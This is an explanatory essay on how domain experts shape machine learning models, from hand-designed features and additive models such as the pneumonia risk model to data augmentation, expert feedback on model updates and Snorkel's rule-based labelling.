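# How domain experts can influence machine learning models that learn their own features

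## From features designed by experts to features learned from data

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to examples so that the model can make predictions about new cases. Doing this well usually takes some knowledge of the subject. Domain experts, such as cardiologists, chemists or linguists, have that knowledge, whether or not they know any machine learning. For decades, they influenced models mainly through feature engineering, in which they helped the practitioner, the person who builds and trains the model, decide which measurable quantities to compute from the raw data and give to the model. These quantities are called features. Since about 2012, deep learning has replaced much of that work. It trains networks with several layers of adjustable calculations, which learn to compute useful features directly from raw data. Experts lost a good deal of control as a result, and their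 other ways of influencing a model now matter more.

### One heartbeat, two models

Atrial fibrillation is a common irregular heart rhythm. Cardiologists look for two signs of it on an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. The gaps between beats vary without any pattern, and the P wave, a small bump that normally comes just before each beat, is missing.

A 30-second ECG trace with 200 samples a second contains 6,000 numbers. In the older method, a program finds the tall spike of each beat and measures the gaps between spikes. Suppose the first gaps in one patient's trace are 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81 seconds, and in another's 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 1.10. The average change from one gap to the next is about 0.02 seconds for the first patient and 0.32 for the second. That average is one feature, and the share of beats with no P wave before them can be another. The program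 has now reduced the 6,000 numbers to two features that a cardiologist could name.

The model then combines the features into a score, for instance

score = w₁ × (variation between beats) + w₂ × (share of missing P waves) + b

and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability of fibrillation. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the model's parameters. Training is the search for good values of them: a computer starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with the labels that cardiologists gave to a stack of old traces, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to shrink the error. The quantity it tries to improve is the objective. For yes-or-no questions the usual objective is the cross-entropy, which charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1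 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

A neural network can start from all 6,000 numbers. Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions*, give the standard recipe. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds an offset to each result, and passes the results through a simple curved function:

output of layer = h(W × input + b)

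The output becomes the input of the next layer. If the first layer has 100 outputs, that layer alone has 600,000 weights, all of them parameters. Training uses the same labels and objective as before, but the model now also computes numbers between its layers, which make up the learned representation. Some of these numbers might track the gap between beats, while others may correspond to nothing a cardiologist has a word for, since no person picked them.

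Practitioners commonly use a variant called a convolutional network for images and traces. *Chemception* (Goh, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) explains that each unit receives only a small window of the input and that the same weights apply at every position, so the network can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. On the heart trace, a window of 20 samples covers a tenth of a second, roughly the length of a P wave.

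A model that learns its features from the whole signal can learn the wrong ones. Suppose that most of the fibrillation traces in the training set came from one hospital, whose recorder leaves a faint mains hum on the signal. The hum then predicts the label. The training objective doesn't distinguish the hum from the heart's activity, so training will strengthen any weights that detect it, and the model will fail at a hospital with a quieter recorder. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real subject, is called a shortcut. The two-feature model can hardly use this one, because neither of its features measures hum.

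### From the Wiener index to ImageNet

Researchers in many fields once spent careers designing features. In computer vision, they counted the directions of edges in each patch of an image or compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Speech engineers cut sound into short slices and recorded the energy in frequency bands spaced to suit human hearing. Chemistry has perhaps the longest record. Goh, Siegel and their co-authors trace its features, which chemists call molecular descriptors, back to the 1940s and the Wiener index, a single number that captures something about a molecule's shape that a chemist already believed to matter. For a hydrocarbon, the index is the sum of the number of bonds between every pair of carbon atoms. Butane, which has four carbons in a row, gives 10. Isobutane has the same atoms in a branched shape and gives 9, and it also boils at a lower temperature.

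The shift to learned features came in 2012, in two contests. One was ImageNet, an annual competition in labelling photographs. Entries were scored by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. Goh and colleagues report that the best systems at the time had error rates of 25 to 30 per cent, and that AlexNet, a deep convolutional network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, reached 16.4 per cent. AlexNet took pixels as its input. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of handwriting recognition, told the New York Times that such jumps in accuracy were very rare (Markoff, 2012, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*). By 2015 deep networks had brought the error below 5 per cent, about the level of a person.

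The other contest was the Merck Molecular Activity Challenge, in which the drug company Merck asked entrants to predict how strongly molecules act on 15 biological targets and processes. The winners were computer scientists and statisticians, none of them chemists. Their leader, George Dahl, was a doctoral student of Hinton's who had been working on speech. On his web page, Dahl credits himself and his collaborators with the first successful deep acoustic models for speech recognition.

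### Did the winners of the Merck contest do without feature engineering?

People often cite the Merck result as proof that a network can replace the chemist. The Hacker News user doobwa (2012) shared the story under the title *How deep learning on GPUs wins datamining contest without feature engineering*. Kaggle, which hosted the contest, is a little more careful in its case study and writes of "little domain-specific feature engineering".

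*Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, by Ma, Sheridan and other Merck researchers with Dahl, reports that the company disguised the names of the descriptors so that nobody could work out its secret compounds. Contestants received thousands of anonymous columns of numbers, from which even a very good chemist would have struggled to invent a new chemical feature.

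But chemists had designed the columns. Merck's paper describes two families of descriptor in these data sets, each combining two atom types with the distance between them, counted in bonds. In the first family, atom pairs, the type records the element, how many neighbours other than hydrogen the atom has, and its number of pi electrons (those in double bonds and similar structures). Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has one pair made up of an end carbon and an oxygen two bonds away, so the column for that pair would hold a 1. The second family sorts atoms into seven classes by their chemical behaviour, including cations, anions, hydrogen donors and acceptors, and water-avoiding atoms. Each of the 15 data sets had between about 4,300 and 9,500 such columns. Ma and colleagues preferred descriptors of substructures to descriptors of the whole molecule because of their previous experience. This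 expert judgement went into every entry in the contest, including the winning one.

The headline is wrong about feature design but closer to the truth about feature selection. Older neural networks in chemistry could handle only a limited number of inputs, so researchers had to cut thousands of descriptors to a few hundred at most before training, which threw away useful information. Merck's researchers found that a network with a single hidden layer of 12 units matched their standard method, the random forest, when it received all the descriptors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits on feature values. They attributed the improvement over older networks to the large input layer and to dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. Dahl and colleagues reached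 a similar view on public data. With 3,764 descriptors available, cutting the list to the best 2,000 or 2,500 usually did little harm, but cutting it to 1,500 or fewer typically caused a large drop in performance. They advise against drastic selection. For some of their networks, they also made extra yes-or-no features, using thresholds borrowed from decision trees.

How large the win looks also depends on the measure. The average R², the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity, rose across the 15 data sets from 0.42 for the random forest to 0.49 for the winning entry. That is a relative gain of 17 per cent, the figure in Kaggle's case study, though Dahl's paper gives "approximately 15%". *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure*, a set of slides by Merck's researchers six years later (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2018), gives plain correlations of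 0.65 and 0.70. These are the square roots of the same two numbers, and they make the gain look much smaller. The winning entry also blended a deep network with two other methods, though the Merck paper credits the network with most of the gain.

According to the slides, descriptors of this kind are "non-redundant, and can defeat DNNs' feature engineering" (a DNN is a deep neural network). A list of atom pairs has much less repetition for the early layers to condense than a photograph does. Merck's team found that extra layers helped only up to three or four, and called deep learning an evolutionary step for their field. They listed better hand-crafted features among the things that might make it revolutionary, but put two question marks beside the item. In *Deep Learning as an Opportunity in Virtual Screening*, Klambauer, Steijaert and colleagues, including some from Johnson & Johnson, considered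 the Merck data used in the contest too small to judge how useful deep learning would be on a drug company's in-house data.

A fairer test of the headline came in 2017 with Chemception, a system that Goh, Siegel and their co-authors described in a paper of the same name. They pointed out that deep learning in chemistry still relied on descriptors designed by experts, and they tried to do without them. Their network received an 80-by-80 greyscale picture of each molecule, drawn as in a school textbook, with a number at each atom's position for its mass and a fixed number for bonds. It was given no descriptors and no concept of valency. They compared it with a network that used fingerprints, a standard set of expert-designed features built on decades of chemistry. Chemception was slightly better at predicting activity against HIV and solvation energy (here, the free-energy change when a molecule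 passes from a gas into water), and slightly worse at predicting toxicity. These roughly equal results are better evidence than the Merck contest that learned features can replace designed ones, but they give no reason to think that learned features are much better.

### Why practitioners switched

In vision and speech, accuracy alone would have been enough. In chemistry the margins were thinner, and other advantages counted for more.

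One of these is transfer between tasks. A network can predict the results of many laboratory tests, or assays, at once. Each assay has its own output, but all of them share the layers underneath, so a quantity learned for one assay can help predict the others. Dahl and colleagues tried this on 19 public assays. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their best network beat the best rival by a statistically significant margin on 14 assays, and there was no significant difference on the other five. Nearly all of this advantage came from the joint training. Going by the scores in the paper, networks trained on one assay at a time did better than gradient-boosted trees (a sequence of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors so far) on eight assays, worse on nine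 and the same on two.

Some of the gain from joint training came from having more data. On an assay for inhibitors of the enzyme SENP8, boosted trees scored 0.672 and the joint network 0.816, but the trees reached 0.815 when the researchers added data from three closely related assays to the trees' training set. The assays of cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down drugs, are stronger evidence for shared features. For the variant 1A2, adding the related data lowered the trees' score from 0.926 to 0.905. The joint network, which could use what the assays had in common without treating them as the same problem, reached 0.938.

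Chemists still have a role in transfer learning. In their 2018 slides, Ma and colleagues found that a second data set helps only if its molecules closely resemble those in the test set and its measurements come from a related experiment. Choosing such a data set takes domain knowledge, and they recommend it as a way to bring that knowledge into a network.

The saving in labour is harder to measure. Merck maintained dozens of models, many of which needed updating about once a month, and it wanted to train each within a day without manual work. Ma and colleagues found a single group of network settings that beat the random forest on 13 of the 15 contest data sets. They chose the settings after studying results on those same data sets, which biases the score upward, but they also checked the settings on 15 others. Chemception required almost no work on features, and the same design was used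 for toxicity, HIV activity and solvation energy.

One commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that the engineering merely moves from features to choices such as the number of layers and the learning rate. This seems right, at least for 2012, since Merck's researchers trained at least 71 networks per data set to find good settings. In their later paper, Dahl's group let a search program make most of these choices. The change for domain experts was that the remaining decisions were about networks, and knowing how a drug binds to an enzyme does not help to set a learning rate.

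### Where hand-made features survive

Data described as "raw" has usually been processed already. Warden makes this point in *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, drawing on years of image processing and of putting models into products. A camera's sensor records one colour at each point of a mosaic. Software then fills in the missing colours, corrects for the tint of the light, and compresses the brightness scale so that dark areas keep more detail, much as the human eye does. The result is the grid of pixels that a vision network receives. Warden regards this processing as feature engineering for human eyes, from which deep learning benefits without its users noticing. The heart trace is processed too. Recorders commonly filter out slow drift and mains hum, and someone judged that 200 samples a second was enough.

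These hidden steps can cause trouble. Warden worked with a team whose network recognised gestures from motion sensors. Supply problems forced the team to change the sensor, and accuracy fell. The old sensor had been combining its measurements into an estimate of the device's orientation, and the replacements did this differently and less well. The team recovered much of the lost accuracy by giving the network the uncombined measurements, which is a point in favour of learned features. In another project, though, Warden improved accuracy by processing the sensor readings before the model saw them. He reconstructed the path of a "magic wand" from the readings, at first only to check whether people had made the right gesture, and then fed pictures of the path to the model.

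Descriptors designed by experts can also remain useful when data sets are small. A network with millions of weights has to learn from examples what a descriptor already supplies, and with few examples it may not manage. In the study of 19 assays, the three on which the tree-based methods did best relative to the networks were among those with the fewest compounds, and there were no closely related assays for the networks to learn from. BLOPIG's *Predicting ADME Properties with Machine Learning*, a post on how the body absorbs and disposes of drugs, uses a public set of 3,521 compounds and reports that two descriptors gave 82 per cent of the performance. Small data sets do not always favour descriptors, however, as Chemception's success with solvation energy came on its smallest data set, which had only 643 compounds.

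Feature engineering has survived best on tabular data. Convolutional networks exploit the fact that in an image, neighbouring pixels are related and the same edge can appear anywhere. The columns of a table (age, postcode, last payment) have no such common layout, so useful features often come from a hunch about what the columns mean. Anthony Goldbloom, Kaggle's founder, gave an example in KDnuggets' *Anthony Goldbloom gives you the Secret to winning Kaggle competitions* (2016). A chain of used-car dealers wanted to predict which cars at auction would be lemons. After many failed ideas, contestants grouped the colours into usual and unusual, and this became one of the most predictive features. Cars in unusual colours were more likely to be reliable.

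Neural networks for tables have improved since then, but the benchmarks that show this may understate the value of hand-made features. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues argue that such comparisons are biased because researchers usually give every model the same standardised data, whereas practitioners often prepare each data set differently and engineer features for it. To correct for this, they built an expert-level preparation for each of ten data sets from Kaggle competitions. More recent evidence is anecdotal. At the 2025 Shell.ai Hackathon, a team called ALCHEMIST published its method as a series of notebooks. The first covers preprocessing and feature engineering, and later ones make predictions with RealMLP, a neural network with defaults tuned for tables, and TabPFN, a network that its developers train in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. This list of steps can't show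 how much each one contributed.

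## What experts could control through features, and what they lost

When people chose a model's features, domain experts could exclude information by leaving a quantity off the list and include a known cause by adding it. If the model was simple enough, they could also see how each quantity affected the output and change that effect by hand. An expert could have some of these four powers without the others. For example, Merck's chemists chose the inputs to the company's random forests, but they could hardly have edited one descriptor's effect across so many trees.

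An additive model offers all four. Practitioners call it a generalised additive model, or GAM. It has one curve per feature, and its score for a given case is the sum of the heights of the curves:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

The heart-rhythm model with two features is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no.

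### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted GAMs to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The aim was to predict the risk of death, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The model adds up the scores from its curves, so a doctor can follow any prediction. An average risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk to about 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to about 30 per cent or higher.

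Most of the 46 features are things a doctor would ask about anyway. A high level of urea nitrogen in the blood can point to kidney damage or heart failure, so a doctor could insist on including that feature. A doctor who thought it wrong to judge patients by whether they came from a nursing home could have that feature removed.

Reading the curves also revealed oddities in the data that an accuracy score would not have shown. The model hardly distinguished between heart rates from 40 to 120 beats a minute, and when the researchers looked into this, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently the normal rates had all been recorded as zero.

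The most important discovery was that the model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Researchers had seen this pattern before, in a mid-1990s project that compared several kinds of model on pneumonia data to prepare for a clinical trial. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature. But a less accurate system, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk.

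Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A model built to decide whom to admit would have recommended sending them home because of their lower death rate.

The project's researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew of several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight for asthma from negative to positive.

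Their caution looks justified in hindsight. The 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and nobody on the earlier project had noticed either pattern. A later abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and says that the old network had probably learned these patterns too, though nobody could interpret the network to confirm this.

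An expert could repair the GAM in one step, by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not push the predictions up or down overall. It is probably better to let the model learn the asthma effect in its own curve and then delete that curve than to remove the asthma column and retrain. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a feature would change the curves of any features correlated with it. The records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and their curves could take over some of asthma's false benefit.

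### Editing the curves by hand

Such an edit used to require someone who could write code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit the curves in a web browser. A user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line through it, delete it or force it to keep rising. After every edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all patients or for a chosen group, and shows which groups the edit affects most. It records each edit with a note of the reason, and users can undo any edit.

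With a physician, the team returned to the pneumonia model and deleted the effect of asthma. They also smoothed a sudden rise in risk at age 87. The model showed a drop in risk after 100, which might have come from the small number of patients that old, and they replaced it by giving the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample and produced two more false alarms among them. The tool showed that these patients were disproportionately women.

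A second model, trained on 26,564 children, predicted which of them should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Editing it required more detailed medical knowledge. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician flattened this dip, suspecting that it arose because doctors delayed sepsis treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The curve for breathing rate had bumps in its upper part. A straight line would have removed them, but it would also have removed a plateau that the physician recognised as the effect of children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who breathe fast but rarely need treatment for sepsis. The team instead made the curve rise without dips and kept the plateau.

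Some of the edits reflected values more than facts. Very low blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician still wanted the model to treat them as high risk, since a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

The benefit of these edits is hard to judge. A test set from the same hospitals contains the same treatment effects, so a model that wrongly treats asthma as a sign of lower risk can score better on it than the corrected model. The team planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital but had no patient outcomes to report. The two cases also don't quite show a doctor without technical skills taking control, because the physician who edited the sepsis model had also trained it, and a machine learning researcher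 made the edits in the pneumonia session after discussing them with a physician.

Experts may also disagree about what to change. Seven data scientists who already used GAMs tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt than to those with a little, and five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they wanted a consistent trend and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone could now "add whatever relationship they want".

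### Why a deep network takes these powers away

Suppose the pneumonia records go into a neural network whose single hidden layer has 100 units. Asthma now has 100 weights, one for each unit, and every unit mixes asthma with the other 45 features before applying its curved function h. Changing a patient's asthma entry from 0 to 1 changes the score by

Σₖ vₖ [h(aₖ + wₖ) − h(aₖ)]

Here wₖ is the weight of asthma in unit k, vₖ is the weight of that unit in the score, and aₖ is the contribution of everything else in the patient's record. Because h is curved and aₖ differs between patients, the effect of asthma also differs between patients. It might lower the predicted risk for a young man with a fever and raise it for an old woman without one. No single parameter represents asthma, so an expert has no curve showing its effect and no simple way to change it.

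A practitioner could set all 100 weights on the asthma column to zero, and the network would then treat every patient as if they had no asthma. But it would still use whatever it had learned from the wheezing column. If the input is an X-ray or a doctor's free-text note, there is no asthma column to remove.

Experts also have less power to include a cause. They can supply a blood test alongside an image, but training determines whether the network uses it, and they can't easily find out. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Learning Interpretable Features* (Melchior, 2022), data scientists see the expert's remaining role as preparing the data, perhaps supplying labels, and judging the results. Some readability remains, as researchers have recognised simple patterns in the early layers of some image networks and higher-level concepts in later ones, but these findings reveal much less than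 a curve for each cause would.

### Race in an X-ray

Experts' ability to exclude information is weakened most, because a network can reconstruct what they left out. Radiologists widely assume that a patient's race is almost impossible to see in a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray networks stayed above 0.9 on data sets they had not been trained on.

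The researchers then looked for the source of the information. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference, and one ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as good as the whole. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays.

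In one experiment, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease patterns may explain more than the other tests suggest. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex well, but their predictions of race were weaker, transferred poorly to another institution, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

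Under either account, information about race gets into the model even if an expert wants to keep it out. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make a medical imaging model "colorblind" by removing the relevant features, and they recommend checking the model's results for each racial group instead. Their experiments show that a network trained to find pneumonia could use race, but not that it does. They connect this ability with earlier studies in which X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients.

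Hand-picked columns can also reveal information that an expert has removed. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so deleting a column never guaranteed that a model couldn't use the information in it. An expert can at least go through a table's other columns and ask which might stand in for the deleted one, but nobody can do this with the pixels of an X-ray.

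### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start, and rejects the common belief that this must reduce accuracy. When the data are structured and the features meaningful, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance much more than switching algorithms did.

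Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 items of information, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see how the score is calculated may not know to allow for that.

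Rudin does not think that a separate explanation solves the problem. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones. Heat maps mark the important parts of an image but don't show what the network does with them. In one of her examples, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

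The pneumonia study supports her on accuracy. A GAM with a few added terms for pairs of features had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, a GAM of this kind was about as accurate as boosted trees. But the GAM for this task had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't examine so many carefully. They printed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

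The usual reply to Rudin is that her argument needs meaningful features, which raw images and text do not supply. A GAM fitted to X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels would have 102,400 curves, each for the brightness of one pixel. A doctor would learn nothing from these curves, because the same spot on the lung falls on a different pixel in every patient. The pneumonia model avoided this problem because its X-ray features, such as lung collapse, were already findings with medical names. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she holds that some forms of it can be built in without losing accuracy. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the answer, are one attempt to do this.

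Melchior accepts Rudin's rule where safety or ethics are at stake, but thinks partial interpretability may be enough in basic science, where the parts of a model that nobody understands yet might lead to a discovery. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help a radiologist, whose work involves both raw images and high stakes. Anyone who wants a black box for tabular data should probably have to justify it, but Rudin's rule would often permit one for images, so experts would need some other kind of control there.

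### How much control did experts really have?

Hand-made features gave experts control, but they also carried the experts' mistakes. For the pneumonia project of the 1990s, medical experts divided age into ten ranges, such as 18–39, 64–68 and 89 and over, and divided other measurements into ranges too. When Caruana and colleagues gave their GAM these ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. That is most of the 0.014 by which the GAM had beaten logistic regression, which used the experts' ranges, so some of the simpler model's apparent weakness came from the ranges themselves.

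Experts could also struggle to understand a model that was readable in principle. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a project with social workers who screened reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, with more than 400 handmade features. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from these features. One was worded "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse. In a separate project, security analysts found raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them, because they were familiar with the logs and could see from them what to investigate.

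These cases weaken the claim that feature engineering put experts in charge. Often a practitioner designed the features, and the expert received a long list in somebody else's vocabulary. But people could at least correct the mistakes, because someone could notice that the age ranges were too coarse or ask why food aid was on the list.

Deep learning still uses expert knowledge. Hansen and Quinon (2023), in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning*, examine a network that classified skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. Dermatologists had labelled its 129,450 training images, so the result depended on medical expertise as well as computing. Van Oort (2021), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge in Deep Learning Systems*, likewise argues that domain knowledge is still essential, but that people now use it in different places and in different ways.

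### Turning advice into a change in the model

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, offer a map of the places where that knowledge can now enter. They start from the usual formula for training:

θ̂ = argmin over θ in Θ of the sum of L(x, y; θ) over all (x, y) in D

Here D is the data set, L is the loss (an objective that training minimises) and Θ is the set of permitted parameter values θ. A practitioner can change any of the three. Experts, for their part, can give feedback about the domain in general or about single cases. This makes six combinations:

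| | Change the data set | Change the loss | Change the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback about the domain** | Add rotated copies of images, because orientation is irrelevant | Add a penalty for unfair predictions | Edit a weight or curve directly |
| **Feedback about single cases** | Label new cases or correct old labels | Charge more for a mistake on a particular case | Add a feature that separates cases the model confuses |

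A practitioner can often act on the same advice in several ways. Suppose a doctor objects that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. The practitioner could retrain the model without the asthmatic patients, add a penalty whenever it rates someone as safer for having asthma, or delete its asthma curve if it has one. The first two also work for a neural network if someone has recorded which patients have asthma. Chen and colleagues regard choosing between these methods as an open problem, and sometimes the advice is too vague to allow a choice. In one of their examples, a lawyer reviewing a model of reoffending has only a general sense of what it should not do. The practitioner then has to get usable advice, perhaps by asking the lawyer to compare pairs of cases.

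The review by Chen and colleagues covers many techniques, but most earlier work dealt with feedback from engineers and data scientists, and many of the papers do not consider a domain expert at all. Researchers do not usually ask doctors or lawyers how to change a data set, and rarely ask them to specify conditions to add to the loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts may struggle to state such conditions mathematically, and that practitioners may struggle to show them the relevant properties of a model. They collected papers by following references from one to the next, so their picture of the field is an informed impression rather than a count. The only kind of update they describe as already common in practice is working with experts to add, remove or redesign features.

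## Teaching through labels, rules and examples

Of the three things a practitioner can change in the training formula, the data set is the one an expert can change with the least mathematics. A network adjusts its weights only to reduce its errors on the training examples, so anyone who chooses the examples and labels also influences the features it learns, without having to name them. For example, if cardiologists label a few hundred ECG traces in which extra beats make the rhythm irregular but the P waves are intact, training will tend to strengthen whatever internal quantities separate these traces from fibrillation.

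### Choosing cases and altering them

Expert labels are expensive, so practitioners try to request the most useful ones. In active learning, a program trains a model on the existing labels, passes the unlabelled cases on which the model is least certain to the expert, then retrains the model and repeats the process. The method works poorly at first when there are very few labels, because the first model's uncertainty is unreliable. It can also miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. A network that relies on mains hum will be confident about every trace that contains hum, so the program will seldom pass one to a cardiologist. Chen and colleagues list other ways to use an expert's judgement of single cases, such as having the expert approve the weight given to a case or recording the decisions the expert makes in ordinary work.

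An expert who knows that some property is irrelevant can ask the practitioner to build this into the data. A skin lesion is the same lesion whichever way up the camera was, so the practitioner adds rotated copies of each image with the label unchanged:

D′ = D ∪ {(h(x), y)}

Here h is the alteration, and (x, y) is an original image with its label. Practitioners call this data augmentation. D′ pairs the same label with images at many angles, so orientation doesn't help the network predict the label. Choosing h takes knowledge of the subject, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

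Added examples can also weaken a shortcut. The practitioner could mix recorded hum into half of the fibrillation traces and half of the normal ones, so that hum predicts very little. Chen and colleagues give the example of a network that relies on the presence of tennis players to detect tennis rackets. The remedy is to generate images of players without rackets and rackets without players. If an expert worries about unequal treatment, the practitioner can represent each group equally in the data set.

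All of this works only if someone has thought of the property and can change it without changing anything else. Hum is easy to add to a recording, for example, but nobody knows how to remove the signs of a patient's race from an X-ray.

### Rules that label the data

A cardiologist who labels traces one at a time may apply the same few tests thousands of times, and it would be quicker to write the tests down once. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) presented a system based on this idea, which they call data programming. The expert writes labelling functions, short programs that take a case and either return a label or abstain. One of their examples labels sentences from medical abstracts that mention a chemical and a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise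 it abstains.

Such rules make mistakes and contradict each other. Snorkel treats their outputs as votes and estimates how far to trust each rule without needing any correct labels. Suppose a cardiologist writes three rules for fibrillation. One checks whether the gaps between beats vary widely, another checks for missing P waves, and the third checks whether the patient takes a blood thinner. Across many unlabelled traces, the gap rule agrees with the P-wave rule 66 per cent of the time and with the prescription rule 58 per cent of the time, while the P-wave and prescription rules agree 54 per cent of the time. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08.

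If the rules err independently, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of trace, then each of these differences equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are the accuracies of the two rules. For the gap rule, this means that

(2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

so 2a − 1 is 0.8, and the rule's accuracy is 0.9, assuming that it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the P-wave rule and 0.6 for the prescription rule. Snorkel has to deal with many rules that often abstain, so it searches for the accuracies that make the whole table of votes most probable, but the information comes from the same agreements and disagreements.

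Now take a trace on which the gap rule votes yes and the other two vote no. A majority vote would give no. If fibrillation and normal rhythm are equally common to begin with, the weighted calculation is

odds of yes = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.57

which is a probability of 2.57 / 3.57, or about 0.72. One fairly reliable rule has outweighed two weak ones.

Snorkel gives the network the probability itself as the label. The training loss for this trace is 0.72 times the loss for a yes plus 0.28 times the loss for a no. With cross-entropy, the network minimises this loss by predicting 0.72, so a doubtful label does not push it towards a confident answer. On six tasks, weighting the votes improved the final model by an average of 5.8 per cent over taking a plain average of them. Weighting makes little difference when the rules seldom conflict. On a set of chemistry abstracts,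 it raised label accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points over a majority vote, compared with 7 points on radiology reports.

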